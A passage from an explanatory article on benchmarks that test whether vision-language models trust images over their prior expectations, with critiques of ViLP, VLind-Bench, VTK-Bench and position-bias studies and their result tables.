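|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 147 | 55.9% |
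| Penalty on expected answers | 32.1% | 385 | 41.9% |
| Extra text about exceptions | 35.1% | 154 | 56.8% |

The penalty gives the lowest adherence, but the model also gives the unusual answer more often when no image justifies it, and loses 14 points on MMMU-Pro, a general test of reasoning about images. The builders' own method, which trains the model on written descriptions of exceptions, avoids this damage. But it could teach the model that exceptions exist rather than to look more closely, so the model is worth testing on ordinary pictures of the same things.

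### Ordinary pictures as a control

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, built such a control into ViLP, a set of 300 questions with three images each. The expected answer is right for one image, and the other two each have a different, unusual answer. One image, for example, shows a ring-shaped soccer ball. Models answer in a single word instead of choosing from a list.

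Luo and colleagues chose answers that people would expect, then checked these choices by giving GPT-4o the questions without the images. It got 92% right when the expected answer was correct and 0% when it was wrong. With the images, it got 91% right when the expected answer was correct and 66% when it was wrong, while people got at least 98% in both cases. A model that had only learned to avoid expected answers would do badly on the images for which those answers are correct.

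The ordinary images also reveal failures unrelated to expectations. LLaVA-OneVision 72B scored 1.7% on the unusual images but only 3% on the ordinary ones, because it wrote long analyses instead of single words.

Each ViLP question starts with a fact that points towards the expected answer. Luo and colleagues thought these facts would mislead models. The facts lowered LLaVA-1.5 13B's accuracy on the unusual images from 41.5% to 35.3%, but raised GPT-4o's from 56% to 66%, perhaps by making it clearer what to look for.

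### Checking knowledge and perception first

A model can't be misled by an expectation that it doesn't have, or be faulted for ignoring something that it could not make out. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, therefore test each model in stages. In one example, the Statue of Liberty holds a sword:

1. Knowledge: with an ordinary picture, does the model know that the statue holds a torch and not a sword?
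2. Perception: with the altered picture, does it recognize that the statue is there and an umbrella is not?
3. Willingness: if the prompt also describes the altered scene in words, will the model accept that the statue holds a sword?
4. Reliance on expectations: will it accept this from the picture alone?

Each stage has a true statement and a false one, and the model must judge both correctly, so a model that always answers "true" scores zero. The final score counts only cases where the model passed the earlier stages.

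| Model | Stage 4, all cases | Stage 4, cases that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 66.4% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 20.9% | 42.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 21.0% | 14.6% |

The last two models look equally good unless the earlier stages are considered. However, the filtering is much heavier here than in ViSiP-Bench. InstructBLIP passed the willingness stage on only about 50 of the 302 scenes and LLaVA-1.5 on about 74, so their final scores come from small and different sets of scenes.

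The perception stage is also too easy. It checks only whether the model recognizes the statue, so a model that can't make out the sword may pass and then appear to rely on its expectations. Some scenes contradict expectations about weight, which a picture can show only indirectly. GPT-4o scored 61% on those and OmniLMM scored zero.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, ask models directly about the disputed detail. They give models a caption with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. They also ask whether anyone is playing soccer, whether the women are, and whether the women are playing volleyball. When models answered all such questions correctly, they filled in the right word at least 90% of the time.

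Models failed most often on questions about the false alternative, such as volleyball for the women. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong expected answer, it got only 16% of these questions right, compared with 88–93% of the others. But the correct answer was always "no" for these questions and "yes" for the others, so a model that tends to say "yes" would show the same pattern. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the model saw. Matched pairs would avoid this problem.

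*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tries a different approach to the same problem, sampling several answers to each question from three models. The chance that at least one answer was right was 15–22 percentage points higher with eight answers than with one. The paper concludes that the models detect the visual evidence but their priors suppress it. However, extra attempts also help random guessing. On a question with two options, the chance of guessing right at least once rises from 50% with one attempt to over 99% with eight. Repeating the experiment without the images would show how much of the gain comes from guessing.

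A more direct test is to make the evidence easier to see. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) added crops and enlarged views of the relevant part of the picture. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so part of the problem was seeing the detail. The same additions made little difference to several open models or reduced their accuracy, so a closer view was not enough for those models.

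### Separating expectations from text in the prompt

A wrong answer that agrees with common sense may come from the prompt rather than the model's prior knowledge. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these sources by making the image, the prompt and prior knowledge point to three different answers. In one example, drones usually have four propellers, but the image shows a different number and the prompt states a third. The model's answer then shows which source it followed.

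VTK-Bench has 300 cases adapted from ViLP, with two conflict questions each. A model first has to answer correctly when all three sources agree, and then give the usual answer without an image. Between 94% and 98% of the cases passed both checks, depending on the model. These are some of the results:

| Model | Follows the image | Follows the prompt | Follows prior knowledge | Prior knowledge, leaving out answers that follow the prompt |
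|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% | 70% |

When they got the answer wrong, all 11 models followed prior knowledge more often than the prompt. Lu and colleagues note that as Qwen3-VL grows, errors from the prompt fall steadily, while those from prior knowledge first rise and then fall. The rise probably occurs because every answer is assigned to one of three sources, and the 2B model follows the prompt so often that fewer answers are left for the other two. If we exclude the answers that follow the prompt, reliance on prior knowledge falls with each increase in model size, as the last column shows.

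A more serious problem with the design is that the answer from prior knowledge is always option A. Lu and colleagues swap the other two answers between B and C but never move this one. Option A is also the right answer in both preliminary checks. A program that always answered "A" would therefore pass both checks, then appear to rely entirely on prior knowledge.

### Preferences for option positions

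Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much such preferences matter in text-only models. They took about 14,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and ran them four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. The table shows the difference in points between each model's best and worst position:

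| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Examples in the prompt can make a preference much worse, perhaps because their correct answers are unevenly spread over the positions. A preference can also be much worse in languages other than English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's difference was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Li and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length before answering were almost free of the problem, but they tested only two such models, both from DeepSeek.

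VTK-Bench requires models to answer with a single letter, so the "direct answer" column is the closest comparison. Differences of that size are too small to explain why most of the models followed prior knowledge 30–50% of the time. However, a position preference probably matters more when the sources conflict and the model is unsure. Repeating every question with the expected answer in each position and averaging the results corrects for this preference.

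Reasoning helps less reliably against expectations about the world. Asking Qwen3-VL 8B to reason step by step raised its adherence on ViSiP-Bench from 42.7% to 47.7%. Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4V's final score on VLind-Bench by almost 10 points but lowered OmniLMM's by more than 30.

### Changing the expectation without retraining

Reordering the answer options is a small shifted-prior test, because the evaluator controls how often the correct answer appears in each position. Evaluators can't control a pretrained model's priors about the world in the same way, but they can sometimes weaken those priors by rewording the question.

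Fang and colleagues measure the strength of an expectation by comparing the probabilities that the model, without the image, gives to its preferred word and to the correct word. If these are 60% and 2%, the strength is 0.60/0.62, or 0.97. They then reword the caption to lower this number without changing what the caption reveals about the picture. In one pair of captions, a woman holds a mushroom either "up to" a girl or "in front of" her. Small differences like this sometimes changed the model's answer. They selected the pairs to show that this can happen, so the experiment does not measure how often it does. The new wording may also have had other effects.

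The picture itself can also lead a model to expect a particular answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) had models count things in altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. Average accuracy was 17%, and removing the backgrounds raised it by 21 percentage points. Asking a model the question without an image, as ViSiP-Bench does, cannot reveal an expectation that depends on the background.

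Users also do not always want the model to follow the picture. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) introduces a test in which the model must answer the same question twice, once from the picture and once from general knowledge, and gets credit only if both answers are right. Neither a model that always follows its expectation nor one that always rejects it can pass.

### What conflict tests share with shifted-prior tests

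A model that repeats its usual answer does badly on both kinds of test, but a model may do well without using the image if it avoids that answer. Both kinds of test therefore need a companion set on which the usual answer is right.

Conflict tests measure what a model does when a picture contradicts something it has learned, not how it learns from a biased training set. The expected answer could come from uneven answers in the training questions, from true facts about the world, or from later training in how to respond. On VQA-CP, an evaluator can retrain the same model with different priors and see whether the problem goes away. With a pretrained model, the nearest equivalent is to fine-tune copies of an open model on data with different answer priors. This shows how the model responds to bias in the fine-tuning data, but not where its original priors came from.

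A shifted-prior test mostly changes how often ordinary pictures occur, while a conflict test uses rare, edited or generated pictures that may be harder to recognize. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 got 78% right on ordinary pictures and 47% on altered versions of them. Some of the 31-point drop may come from the unfamiliar pictures, and some from the prompts, which mentioned the usual expectation before asking the question.

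Almost every picture in a conflict test contradicts what the model expects, but pictures seldom do this in ordinary use. If 5% of a user's pictures contradicted the model's expectations, GPT-5's expected accuracy would be about 77%. For someone inspecting products for rare defects, accuracy on the unusual pictures may matter far more than this average.
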